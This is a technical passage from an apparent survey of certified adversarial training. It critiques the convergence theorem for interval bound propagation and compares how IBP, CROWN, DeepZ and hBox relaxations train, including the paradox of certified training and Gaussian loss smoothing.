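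The factor $\delta\lambda_0$ in the numerator appears in the theorem, in Section 4.3 and on the poster, but it doesn't follow from equation 14. It also contradicts the paper's special case for $\epsilon = 0$, which gives a width of order $n^8 d^3/(\lambda_0^4 \delta^4)$. When $\delta\lambda_0$ is small, the extra factor makes the required width look much smaller than it is. Correcting the error changes the powers of $\delta$ and $\lambda_0$ but not the form of the theorem.

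The power of $n$ in the cap matters more than it may seem. Equation 14 requires

$$\frac{c'\,\delta\,\lambda_0^2}{d^{1.5} n^3} > \frac{c_1\, n\, d\,\epsilon}{\delta},$$

with constants $c'$ and $c_1$. Solving for $\epsilon$ moves the $n$ on the right-hand side to the left, which gives $n^4$ in the denominator instead of $n^3$. The printed cap is therefore too generous by a factor of $n$. It admits radii for which the denominator of the width formula is negative, and for those radii the proof gives no guarantee at all.

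With these corrections, training still certifies every example with high probability when the radius is small enough and the width is large enough. Several steps can each fail with probability $\delta$, so the total failure probability is a small multiple of $\delta$, which again changes only constants.

### A moment of full certification

The theorem shows that IBP certifies every training example at some point in training, but not that the loss tends to zero. The proof controls the Gram matrix only until $t_{\text{available}}$, and it ends once the certified margins are positive. Wang and colleagues claim that training converges "linearly", which in this field means exponentially fast, but that would require the decay bound that fails.

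The certificates do last, however, once the total loss is below $\log 2$. Every individual loss is then below $\log 2$ too, so IBP certifies every example. Gradient flow never raises the total loss, so this remains true even after the weights leave the region that the proof controls. The loss may still be above $\log 2$ when IBP first certifies every example, because many small margins can add up to a larger loss. But when every example is certified, $1/L$ grows at a rate of at least $0.26\,\lambda_0/n$, so the additional time is less than $6n/\lambda_0$. This calculation isn't in the paper either, and it doesn't change any of the powers in the corrected conditions.

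At a fixed width, this kind of proof cannot show that the logistic loss tends to zero. That loss vanishes only if the margins grow without limit, and weights that stay within a distance $R$ of their start can produce only a limited margin. Squared loss has finite targets, so Du and colleagues could prove that the error goes to zero. The theorem of Zou and colleagues shows the same contrast for ordinary training, because with logistic loss its required width grows in proportion to one over the target loss.

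When every training example is certified, true robust accuracy on the training set is also 100%, since it can't be lower than certified accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the IBP bounds then accurately reflect the network's robustness. This is true for the share of training examples that are robust at the chosen radius, but the bounds on the margins may still be loose, and the theorem gives no guarantee for new inputs.

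## How close do the theorem's conditions come to real training?

The theorem's conditions are far from those of practical training. For a task with two MNIST digits, they allow a perturbation radius of about $10^{-26}$ and require about $10^{45}$ hidden neurons. IBP training on MNIST in practice uses radii of 0.1 to 0.4, and the largest of Gowal and colleagues' three networks has 230,000 hidden neurons.

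### The conditions in numbers

Wang and colleagues ran their own experiment on the digits 2 and 5 from MNIST, whose training set contains 11,379 images of those digits, each with 784 pixels. The table below is an illustration, not a measurement. It sets the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ to 1, the failure probability $\delta$ to 0.1 and all omitted constants to 1.

| Version of the conditions | Radius must be below | Width needed at radius 0 |
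|---|---|---|
| Theorem as published | $3.9 \times 10^{-22}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{43}$ |
| Equation 14, solved correctly | $3.5 \times 10^{-26}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{45}$ |
| Equation 14 with input lengths included | $1.2 \times 10^{-27}$ | $8.3 \times 10^{50}$ |

MNIST stores 256 grey levels, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is about 0.004, or $10^{23}$ times the radius in the second row. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding $10^{-26}$ to a pixel value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

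The omitted constants make the figures worse. One of them is proportional to the length of the shortest image. No MNIST image is longer than 28, so this constant is at most 0.023. Restoring it alone lowers the cap on the radius by a factor of more than 40 and raises the width by a factor of more than 1,900. The eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ matters even more. If it is 0.1 instead of 1, the cap falls by a factor of 100 and the width rises by a factor of 10,000.

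The conditions remain unrealistic even for a tiny dataset. For two training points in the plane, at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, $\lambda_0$ is about ½, and the formulas in the last row give a cap of 0.00002 and a width of 1.3 billion.

The theorem requires enormous width even at radius 0, where IBP training is the same as ordinary training. Ordinary networks fit MNIST with a few hundred neurons, far fewer than the proof requires. The theorem also caps the radius, a condition with no counterpart in ordinary training.

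### The eigenvalue depends on the radius

The Gram matrix behind $\lambda_0$ contains $\epsilon$, so $\lambda_0$ is not a fixed property of the data. The cap is therefore implicit:

$$\epsilon < \frac{\delta^2\, \lambda_0(\epsilon)^2}{d^3 n^4}.$$

Very small radii still satisfy the condition, because the eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ hardly changes near $\epsilon = 0$. But finding the largest allowed radius requires knowing how $\lambda_0$ changes as the radius grows. Wang and colleagues conjecture that $\lambda_0$ can become very small at large radii and that this partly explains why training fails there.

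A calculation not in the paper supports the first half of the conjecture. In ordinary training, different images activate different neurons, so gradient descent can raise one margin without moving all the others in the same way. At a large radius, almost every supporting neuron is off and almost every opposing neuron is on for every image in a class. The certified margins of that class then respond to weight changes almost as a linear model's would. A linear model with $d$ inputs and one shared offset can adjust at most $d + 1$ margins independently, so the Gram matrix is nearly singular when a class has more than $d + 1$ images.

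To make this precise, take $N$ images of one class, each of length $\ell$, and let $p$ be the share of supporting neurons that are on for an image at the start. Consider weighted combinations of the images in which the pixels cancel and the weights sum to zero. There are at least $N - d - 1$ independent combinations of this kind. An opposing neuron that is on for every image contributes nothing to them. Contributions come only from supporting neurons that are on for some images and from opposing neurons that are off for some. By symmetry, an opposing neuron is off for an image as often as a supporting neuron is on, so both cases have probability $p$. Adding the two groups and averaging over the combinations gives

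$$\lambda_0 \;\le\; \frac{N}{N - d - 1}\; p\,\big(\ell + \epsilon\sqrt{d}\big)^2.$$

MNIST has 5,958 training images of the digit 2, and a typical digit has a length of about 9. If all of them had that length, the upper limit on $\lambda_0$ would be:

| Radius | Upper limit on $\lambda_0$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47 |
| 0.02 | 9 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | below $10^{-9}$ |

We can conclude little from the first two rows, since the true eigenvalue may be far lower. The last two rule out the value of 1 used in the illustration. A small eigenvalue means slow progress on some combinations of margins, but it doesn't prove that training fails.

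### The experiment on two digits

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks of various widths to separate the 2s from the 5s. They used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, for 70 epochs and kept the radius fixed from the first step. They had three findings:

- At equal width, IBP training ended with a higher training error than ordinary training.
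- At radius 0.04, the IBP error stayed far from zero even at a width of 80,000, the most that fitted into the memory of their graphics processor.
- At still larger radii, networks with 2,000 and 5,000 neurons ended with errors close to 50%.

A network that gives every image the same label has an error near 50%. If it always answered "two", it would misclassify the 5,421 fives, which make up 47.6% of the training set.

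The paper describes these results as matching the theorem. They don't contradict it, but they don't test it either, because the radius of 0.04 is more than $10^{24}$ times the corrected cap and 80,000 neurons are a tiny fraction of the required width. A test would look for a radius below which wider networks reach zero error and above which they don't.

Interval training can work at radii above 0.04. Gowal and colleagues used deeper networks and a gradually rising radius, and certified most test images of all ten digits at radius 0.1. The experiment's failure at 0.04 is therefore specific to its setup, and it has several possible explanations. There may be no network with one hidden layer and no biases that has positive interval bounds on all 11,379 boxes. The construction that guarantees a certifiable network doesn't rule this out, because it uses two hidden layers and biases. It is also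 possible that such a network exists but gradient descent doesn't find it from a random start, or would need more than 70 epochs to do so.

Widening the network also makes the start of training harder. Under the theorem's initialisation, the average certified margin at radius 0.04 falls from about −560 with 2,000 neurons to about −3,500 with 80,000.

### No guarantee is not a proof of failure

Wang and colleagues write that IBP training above the cap is "not guaranteed to converge under our analysis". Proving that training fails would require a different theorem, showing that a large radius leaves a positive error at the end of training. The impossibility theorems for interval arithmetic don't show this, because they concern which networks exist and don't analyze training.

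The simplest case, a single training image, can be settled completely, and the answer is instructive. (This argument is new and uses the theorem's network and initialisation.) With only one image, a supporting neuron never has to oppose anything. There are two possibilities:

1. **No supporting neuron is on at the start.** None of them ever receives a gradient, so they contribute nothing to the certified margin. The opposing neurons can shrink to zero at best. The margin never becomes positive, and training fails.
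2. **At least one supporting neuron is on.** Gradient flow raises its lower bound, so it stays on. The certified margin keeps rising at a rate that doesn't fade while the image lacks a certificate, and IBP certifies the image after a finite time.

At radius 0.1, roughly one supporting neuron in $10^{12}$ is on for a typical digit. A network with 80,000 neurons has about 40,000 supporting ones, so the chance that any of them is on is less than one in a million. Training on this one image therefore almost certainly fails, but it would almost certainly succeed with $10^{14}$ neurons.

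Training can provably fail at a realistic width and still succeed at a larger one. For one image, adding width works at any radius smaller than the value of the brightest pixel. The theorem's formula would cap the radius for the same image at about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, even with its constants set to 1, so in this case the cap comes entirely from the method of proof.

The argument fails with two classes because a step that helps one image can switch off a neuron needed for another. Whether width can make up for a large radius on a real dataset is an open question.

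### What the theorem leaves out

| Real training | The theorem | Proved for ordinary training? | Proved for IBP training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several hidden layers | One | Yes | No |
| Finite steps on batches of examples | Infinitely small steps on all examples | Yes | No |
| Many classes | Two | Yes | No |
| Radius rises from zero | Fixed radius | Does not apply | No |
| Weights move far from their start | Weights barely move | In some settings | No |

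Wang and colleagues list deeper networks, a changing radius and a looser cap as future work. No later theorem appears to cover any of these for IBP, although theory for ordinary training has advanced.

**Depth** matters for interval bounds because, under He initialisation, an extra hidden layer of width $m$ multiplies the interval widths by about $\sqrt{m/\pi}$. With two hidden layers, the starting deficit in the certified margin would therefore grow in proportion to $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$. The gradients of the bounds would grow too, so the comparison between the time needed and the time available would have to be redone.

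Jakhmola (2025), in *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures*, claims exponential convergence for nearly any architecture, including convolutional and residual networks. The main condition is that the network has at least $nM$ parameters, where $n$ is the number of examples and $M$ the number of outputs. For the two MNIST digits and a single output, that is 11,379 parameters, which a hidden layer of 15 neurons already exceeds. The theorem covers ordinary training with squared loss and states that, for all times $t$ up to a chosen end $T$,

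$$\|y - F_t\| \le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\, \|y - F_0\|,$$

where $F_t$ lists the network's outputs, $y$ lists the targets and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue that the Gram matrix reaches between times 0 and $T$.

This guarantee does not show that the error goes to zero, because the rate may depend on $T$. If the error falls steadily but levels off at half its initial value, a bound of this form still holds up to any chosen $T$, with a rate of at most $(\log 2)/T$. Proving that the error goes to zero would require a rate that stays above a fixed positive number for all time. The older proofs get such a rate from the network's large width.

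The extension to ReLU has another gap. If every neuron in a hidden layer is off for two different examples, the two outputs have identical gradients and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Random weights and biases produce this state with positive probability, so the claim that it has probability zero can't be right. This gap is serious for interval training because large radii tend to switch neurons off. Squared loss is also a poor fit for interval training, because it pushes a certified margin back down once the margin exceeds its target.

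The most reliable of the later results, and also the narrowest, is in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu wrote the Gram matrix argument for a two-layer network in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. ("Neural tangent kernel" is the usual name for this Gram matrix.) The result covers ordinary training with squared loss and a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh. If $\lambda_0$ is positive and the network is wide enough, then gradient flow exists, is unique and reduces the squared error exponentially.

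Zhu also calculated how wide is wide enough, using numerical estimates of $\lambda_0$ for random inputs:

| Training examples | Inputs per example | Neurons to control the Gram matrix at the start | Neurons to keep it stable during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 16 | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Even without any perturbation, the required width for 16 examples is more than a thousand trillion neurons. This confirms that the extreme widths come from the proof technique. Zhu acknowledges that the theorem has little practical applicability.

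A similar check would be worth doing for IBP. The published proof contains an inequality that points the wrong way, and Lean would have rejected it. But the existing code wouldn't carry over directly, for two reasons:

- **Kinks.** The proof needs a smooth activation. Switching from ReLU to tanh wouldn't make IBP smooth, because the radius $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero.
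- **Initialisation.** Zhu starts with pairs of identical neurons whose output weights are 1 and −1, so the network's output is exactly zero. Interval arithmetic doesn't notice that the two neurons are copies. It combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, so the certified margin starts as low as before.

Increasing the radius gradually during training wouldn't raise the cap on the target radius much while the weights stay near their starting values. The gradual increase avoids the large initial loss, but the network must still offset the width of its intervals when the radius reaches its target. In the MNIST illustration, the weight movement allowed by the proof of Wang and colleagues makes this possible only up to a radius of about $10^{-15}$, which is far larger than $10^{-26}$ but still too small to be useful in practice.

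The restriction on movement is therefore the main obstacle. In the illustration, each neuron's weight vector has a length of about 28 and may move at most $3.5 \times 10^{-14}$. At radius 0.04, a typical digit has a deficit of $12.5\sqrt{m}$, and moving every neuron by one unit can recover at most about $10\sqrt{m}$. The neurons therefore have to move an average distance of at least 1.2 before the digit can have a positive certified margin. That is only 4% of the vector's length, but more than $10^{13}$ times the limit in the proof.

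Researchers call training "lazy" when the weights barely change. Zhu points out that lazy training is known not to describe how practical networks learn features. The mismatch is worse for IBP because, at any useful radius, the bounds can become tight only if the weights change more than lazy training allows. A theorem about realistic interval training would have to cover these larger changes.

### Intervals over the weights: a different convergence problem

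Some reports that interval bounds make training diverge concern a different problem. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), for example, considers an attacker who alters the training data as well as the test input. Every allowed version of the training set leads to a different trained network, so FullCert tracks all these networks at once by replacing each weight with an interval and running all of training in interval arithmetic.

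In IBP training, the weights are ordinary numbers, and the intervals describe only the inputs and neurons. Each training step recomputes these intervals from the input box, so looseness doesn't carry over to the next step. FullCert's intervals persist between steps, so their errors compound.

A one-weight example shows how. (The numbers are new, but the mechanism is the one that Lorenz and colleagues describe.) Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, where the attacker chooses a training value $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1. Start at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. Each update is

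$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.5\,(\theta - x).$$

Training converges to $x$ for every choice of $x$, so the true range of final weights is 0.9 to 1.1. But the update uses $\theta$ twice, and interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent. Each step therefore multiplies the interval's radius by 1.5 and adds 0.05, when it should halve the radius and add 0.05.

| Steps | True range of the weight | Interval bounds |
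|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.63 to 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.64 to 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.87 to 1.07 | 0.31 to 1.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 to 1.10 | −4.67 to 6.67 |

Lorenz and colleagues analyse this behaviour for a loss with a single optimum, bounded gradients and a shrinking learning rate. If the bounds were exact, certified training would converge precisely when gradient descent converges on every allowed dataset. With intervals, their proof sketch guarantees progress only while the interval of weights doesn't contain the optimum. Once it does, the gradient's interval includes both positive and negative values, and the bounds begin to diverge. Subtracting one interval from another also adds their radii, so the interval of weights can never shrink. They conclude that few steps and a small learning rate give the best certificates.

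The FullCert experiments used very small radii for both kinds of change: $10^{-3}$ on a two-dimensional toy dataset and $10^{-4}$ on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. Starting from models at 50% accuracy, FullCert certified 75% of the test examples on the toy dataset and 60% on MNIST. Pretraining on 100 unaltered examples improved the results because it left fewer steps to certify.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) later proposed a remedy in *MIBP-Cert*. They describe a complete training step, including the forward pass, the gradients and the update, as one optimisation problem and solve it exactly for the smallest and largest value of each weight. They reduce the result to intervals only between steps. In the one-weight example, this treats the two copies of $\theta$ as the same number and gives the true range at every step. Each training step requires solving two optimisation problems per weight,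 which restricts the method to small models.

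## Why do loose interval bounds train better than tighter ones?

Interval bounds are loose, but they change gradually as the weights change, so gradient descent can work well on the resulting loss. Many tighter relaxations produce a rougher loss. At large perturbation radii, networks trained with them usually end with lower certified accuracy than IBP-trained networks, a result that researchers call the paradox of certified training. At small radii, the tighter bounds often lead to higher certified accuracy. Experiments support the idea that rougher losses contribute to the gap at large radii, but roughness doesn't explain all of it.

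### The paradox in numbers

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations on MNIST. They measured tightness by recording how many test images each relaxation certified on one ordinarily trained convolutional network, at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. They then trained a network of the same design with each relaxation and used that relaxation to certify it at radius 0.3. Their tightness measure is the area under the curve of certified accuracy, which the middle column converts into an average over those radii.

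| Relaxation | Average certified accuracy on the fixed network | Certified accuracy after training with the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 10% | 86.8% |
| hBox | 25% | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 31% | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 43% | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 48% | 70.2% |

DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and is equivalent to the linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons but keeps exact linear formulas for the others. CROWN-IBP, as used here, keeps its linear bound throughout training instead of switching to IBP.

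The hBox result is the most informative because hBox is at least as tight as IBP on every network. With the weights for which IBP certifies the most examples, hBox certifies at least as many, so hBox's best result can't be worse than IBP's. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent must have found worse weights when training with hBox.

For the other relaxations, the order of tightness depends on the network. On the IBP-trained network at radius 0.3, IBP certifies 86.8% of the images, while CROWN and DeepZ each certify less than 47%. On the CROWN-trained network, IBP certifies none. Training adapts a network to the relaxation used during training, so a fair comparison must use the same verifier for every network.

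*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison, using the complete verifier MN-BaB on a network with about 5,000 parameters. On MNIST at radius 0.3, certified accuracy was 77.23% after IBP training and 66.69% after CROWN training. At radius 0.1, the gap was much smaller, with 91.23% for IBP and 90.04% for CROWN.

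Tighter bounds can also train better than looser ones. On a fully connected network at radius 0.1, Jovanović and colleagues certified 92.5% with DeepZ and 89.5% with IBP. They acknowledge that the paradox rarely appears at small radii, so any explanation must also account for the radius.

### How a tighter bound can jump

Jovanović and colleagues argue that two properties matter besides tightness. One is continuity: a small change in the weights should cause only a small change in the bound. A network with a single neuron shows how CROWN violates it. Let

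$$f(x) = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

where $w$ is the only parameter. The neuron's input $z = x + w$ lies between $w - 1$ and $w + 1$. CROWN's lower line for an unstable neuron is $z$ if the upper limit is larger in size than the lower limit and 0 otherwise, so it switches at $w = 0$.

| $w$ | True minimum of $f$ | IBP lower bound | CROWN's lower line | CROWN lower bound |
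|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | $z$ | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | $z$ | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | $z$ | 0.9 |

As $w$ passes zero, the CROWN bound drops from 1 to almost 0, although the true minimum doesn't change. The slope of the bound is 0 on the left of the jump and 1 on the right, so the gradient doesn't reflect the drop on either side. If an update on another training example moves $w$ slightly above zero, this example's loss rises abruptly.

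If $x$ instead ranges from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, the same calculation gives a jump of size $\epsilon$. Smaller radii also leave fewer neurons unstable. Both effects fit the observation that the paradox fades at small radii.

hBox jumps at a different point, when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the true result is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox treats them separately and computes a lower bound of $-(1 + w)$, which approaches −2 as $w$ approaches 1. At $w = 1$ it switches to the exact formulas, the two copies cancel, and the bound rises to 0. IBP's bound stays at −2 beyond that point. Here IBP avoids the jump only because it stays loose.

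Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and DeepZ are always continuous. IBP computes its bounds from sums, products and ReLUs, which are all continuous. DeepZ's two lines have slope $u/(u - l)$, where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input. This slope approaches 1 as $l$ rises to zero and 0 as $u$ falls to zero, so the lines converge to the exact formula for a stable neuron. DeepZ still trains poorly, so continuity can't be the only property that matters.

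### Sensitivity to the weights

The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by $\delta$ along the gradient and hold the other weights fixed. They write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in $\delta$ and define sensitivity as the highest degree that can occur.

For IBP and hBox the degree is 1. Affine layers only add and scale the limits, and ReLU either keeps a limit or replaces it with zero. DeepZ and CROWN multiply expressions that contain $\delta$, because the slope $u/(u - l)$ itself depends on the weights. The degree therefore grows with every layer, up to

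$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1},$$

where $M$ is the layer width and $B$ is the number of hidden layers minus one. For four hidden layers of 400 neurons, this is about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$. CROWN-IBP has a lower limit, of order $M^{B+1}$, since it computes the limits for hidden neurons with intervals.

A function of high degree can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. But the formula gives only the highest possible degree, and the actual bound may be much simpler. The formula also assumes that every hidden layer contains an unstable neuron. Layers without one don't raise the degree, so training is again easier at small radii.

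### Do these properties explain the results?

Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with all five relaxations on four datasets. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for the settings not covered above. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. "FC" means a fully connected network and "conv" a convolutional one. CROWN ran out of memory on CIFAR-10.

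| Relaxation | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, FC | FashionMNIST, FC | FashionMNIST, conv | SVHN, conv | CIFAR-10, conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | Yes | 74.0 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | No | Yes | 57.0 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| DeepZ | Yes | No | 64.2 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | No | No | 70.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| CROWN | No | No | 57.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | – |

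IBP is the only relaxation with both properties, and it has the best result in every column but one. In that column, CROWN-IBP leads by 0.7 points, which is less than the variation between IBP runs with different random seeds. These results are weak evidence that the two properties explain IBP's success, because IBP also differs from the other relaxations in many other ways. The properties also don't predict how the other relaxations rank, since CROWN-IBP lacks both but often comes second.

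Jovanović and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments with other initialisations, optimisers and learning rates, and report that their conclusions held throughout. The results for the convolutional network support this. But on the fully connected network, doubling the learning rate cut IBP to 61.1%, while CROWN-IBP reached 70.3%, so IBP's lead on that network in the original experiments partly reflects settings that suited it.

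Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of continuity more directly by loosening IBP, widening every interval before each ReLU. One version moves both limits outwards by a fixed amount $\omega$. The others move them by an amount of at most $\omega$ that jumps repeatedly as the limits change, which makes these versions tighter than the fixed one but discontinuous. The table gives average certified accuracy on MNIST over four runs.

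| $\omega$ | No jumps | 1 jump per unit | 100 jumps per unit | 1,000 jumps per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 20.1% | 11.3% |

The tighter bounds train better when the jumps are few or small. When there are many large jumps, accuracy falls to that of a constant prediction, even though the bounds are still tighter than in the version without jumps, so discontinuity alone can ruin training. The experiment doesn't show how much damage the jumps in CROWN do, because those occur in different places and have different sizes.

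Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the existing relaxations, but none of their modified versions outperformed IBP. Making CROWN always use the line $z$ for unstable neurons stops it from switching between lines, but introduces a new jump when a neuron's upper limit crosses zero. Using the same line for inactive neurons as well removes that jump, but makes the bounds much looser. Both variants trained worse than CROWN.

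### Smoothness of the loss landscape

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) investigated the difficulty by measuring how smooth the loss was during training. At regular points, they measured how much the loss varied along the gradient direction, how far apart two successive gradients were, and how much their directions differed. All three values are low when the loss is smooth.

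In training on CIFAR-10 with a target radius of 8/255, the loss at the start of the ramp-up was 1.64 for IBP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for DeepZ, as expected from the tightness of their bounds. By the end, IBP had the lowest loss of the three. Its loss varied little along the gradient throughout training, while the other two went through phases with large variations and unstable gradients.

To explain the difference, Lee and colleagues treat IBP as a linear relaxation that encloses each ReLU between two horizontal lines. Every linear relaxation bounds the logit differences by linear functions of the input, with some slope $g$ that depends on the weights. Leaving out the average over examples and the maximum over classes, they show that the gradients at two nearby weight settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by at most

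$$2\epsilon\,\|\nabla g\| + M\,\|\nabla g(\theta_2) - \nabla g(\theta_1)\| + C\,\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|,$$

where $M$ now limits the length of the inputs and $C$ is a constant. For IBP, $g$ is zero and the first two terms vanish. For other relaxations they remain, and the first one grows with the radius.

This suggests that IBP is smoother but doesn't prove it, because the formula gives only an upper limit and $C$ also depends on the relaxation. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theorem assumes a continuity that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP lack. Strictly, IBP violates the assumption too, because its gradient changes abruptly wherever a ReLU switches or a weight crosses zero.

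Lee and colleagues then designed a method intended to give both tight bounds and a smooth loss. It works like CROWN-IBP, except that the lower line for an unstable neuron may have any slope between 0 and 1. The method picks a random slope for each neuron, takes one large gradient step that lowers the loss bound, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Most slopes end at 0, which makes the loss smoother. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their smaller network, verified with each method's own bounds.

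| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
| 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% | 33.10% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

DeepZ leads IBP by almost 7 points at the smallest radius but trails it at 6/255 and above. The new method is close to the best result at 2/255 and leads by at most 2 points at every larger radius.

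Smoothness alone is not enough. When Lee and colleagues set every lower slope for unstable neurons to 0, the loss became smooth, but the bounds loosened and the results got worse. On a deeper network at 8/255, their method certified 31.56%, less than the 33.06% that Zhang and colleagues had reached by switching from CROWN-IBP to IBP during the ramp-up. Lee and colleagues attribute that schedule's success to smoothness too, because it gradually introduces the smoother IBP loss.

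### Smoothing the loss with noise on the weights

Balauca and colleagues left the relaxations unchanged and smoothed the loss instead. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[L(\theta + \sigma \xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlike in randomised smoothing, the noise affects only the weights and only during training, so the final certificate is still deterministic.

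Balauca and colleagues prove that, as long as the original loss doesn't grow too fast, the smoothed loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order, even if the original loss has jumps. They also argue that smoothing makes local minima shallower. Too little noise leaves bad minima in place, and too much can move or erase the good ones.

Since nobody can compute the average exactly, they tried two ways to estimate its gradient:

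- **PGPE** (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) draws random changes to the weights and compares the loss after adding each change with the loss after subtracting it. It moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. It needs no derivatives, so it also works with relaxations that have none.
- **RGS** (randomised gradient smoothing) calculates ordinary gradients at a few randomly changed weights and averages them. It's up to 40 times faster.

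The PGPE and RGS estimates can point in opposite directions. In the one-neuron example at $w = 0.05$, just to the right of the jump, the ordinary gradient of the CROWN bound is 1, so the bound rises to the right. With noise of size $\sigma = 0.1$, the gradient of the smoothed bound is −2.83, which points left, across the jump and towards the higher value. PGPE estimates this smoothed gradient, while RGS averages the slopes of 0 and 1 on the two sides and gets 0.69, which points right. (These numbers are a new calculation.) Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous.

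### When tighter bounds win

With PGPE, the order of the relaxations reverses. The table gives certified accuracy under MN-BaB for the small network.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, standard training | CROWN, standard training | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
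| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

CROWN now beats IBP in every row. But standard IBP training is still the best method overall at the two larger radii, and smoothing lowers CROWN's result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Part of the reversal may come from the different starting points. PGPE is so slow that Balauca and colleagues started it from adversarially trained networks, whereas standard training started from random weights. Interval bounds are usually very loose on adversarially trained networks, which puts IBP at a disadvantage. PGPE also explores only 128 directions per step with the usual 256 loss evaluations, far fewer directions than the network has weights.

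RGS avoids this problem because it uses the same initialisation and schedule as standard training. It's also fast enough for a five-layer network. The table compares it with IBP and with the mixed loss of MTL-IBP. A dash means Balauca and colleagues list no result.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
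| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | 18.07% | – | 19.73% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | 88.68% | – | 87.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | 29.62% | – | 25.25% |

At small radii, CROWN with RGS has the highest certified accuracy on this network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN without smoothing is almost 8 points better than IBP, and RGS adds less than 2 points. At large radii, IBP still has the highest accuracy, by almost 4 points on CIFAR-10.

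Starting from IBP-trained weights closes that gap. Further training with CROWN and RGS raises certified accuracy from 87.71% to 88.69% on MNIST and from 29.12% to 29.25% on CIFAR-10. So good solutions for the tighter bound exist near the IBP solution, but training from a random start doesn't reach them.

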